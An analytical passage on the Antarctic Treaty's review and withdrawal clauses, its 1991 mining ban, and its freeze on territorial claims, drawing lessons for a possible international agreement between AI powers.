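Moorhouse cites the Antarctic Treaty's provision for a review after thirty years as a safeguard that arguably made the treaty possible, since the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove to be. *The Antarctic Treaty* has no expiry date, and any country with a vote has been able to call a review conference since June 1991. But the provision is weaker than it sounds, because every voting country must ratify any amendment that a majority at the conference approves. If some have not done so within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

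The review therefore keeps the veto but lets members threaten to leave. This threat is most useful to countries that would do well outside the treaty, so the stronger parties have an advantage even here. No country appears to have called a review conference.

The members of the Antarctic Treaty reversed their policy on mining. The US Office of Technology Assessment explained the background in *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 report. The 1959 treaty did not mention minerals, partly because its negotiators knew how hard a broader agreement would be. In the 1980s its members negotiated rules for mining, expecting agreement to be much easier before anyone made a major discovery. Moorhouse uses similar reasoning to argue for early deals. In 1988 the members adopted a convention that would have permitted regulated mining, but Australia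 and France then refused to ratify it. In 1991 the members signed a protocol that banned mining. The change was probably easier because nobody had opened a mine, so no company or government had profits to defend.

The ban itself will be much harder to reverse. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), a post by a coalition of conservation groups, says that the protocol does not expire in 2048, contrary to common belief. From that year, any voting country may call a conference to review it, but lifting the ban would require a binding set of rules for mining and ratification by all 26 countries that had a vote when the protocol was signed. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause that applies from January 2048.

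The Antarctic Treaty's most useful idea for an AI agreement may be how it handles disputed territory. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects them, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. A government cannot improve its legal position by building more bases, the way Portugal did by settling Brazil. Two AI powers could agree that any renegotiation would start from their original shares, whatever each had built in the meantime. This would remove one reason to race, but a power that had become strong enough to take everything could ignore it. The Antarctic rule has not faced that test, because no country has yet wanted the continent enough to fight for it.
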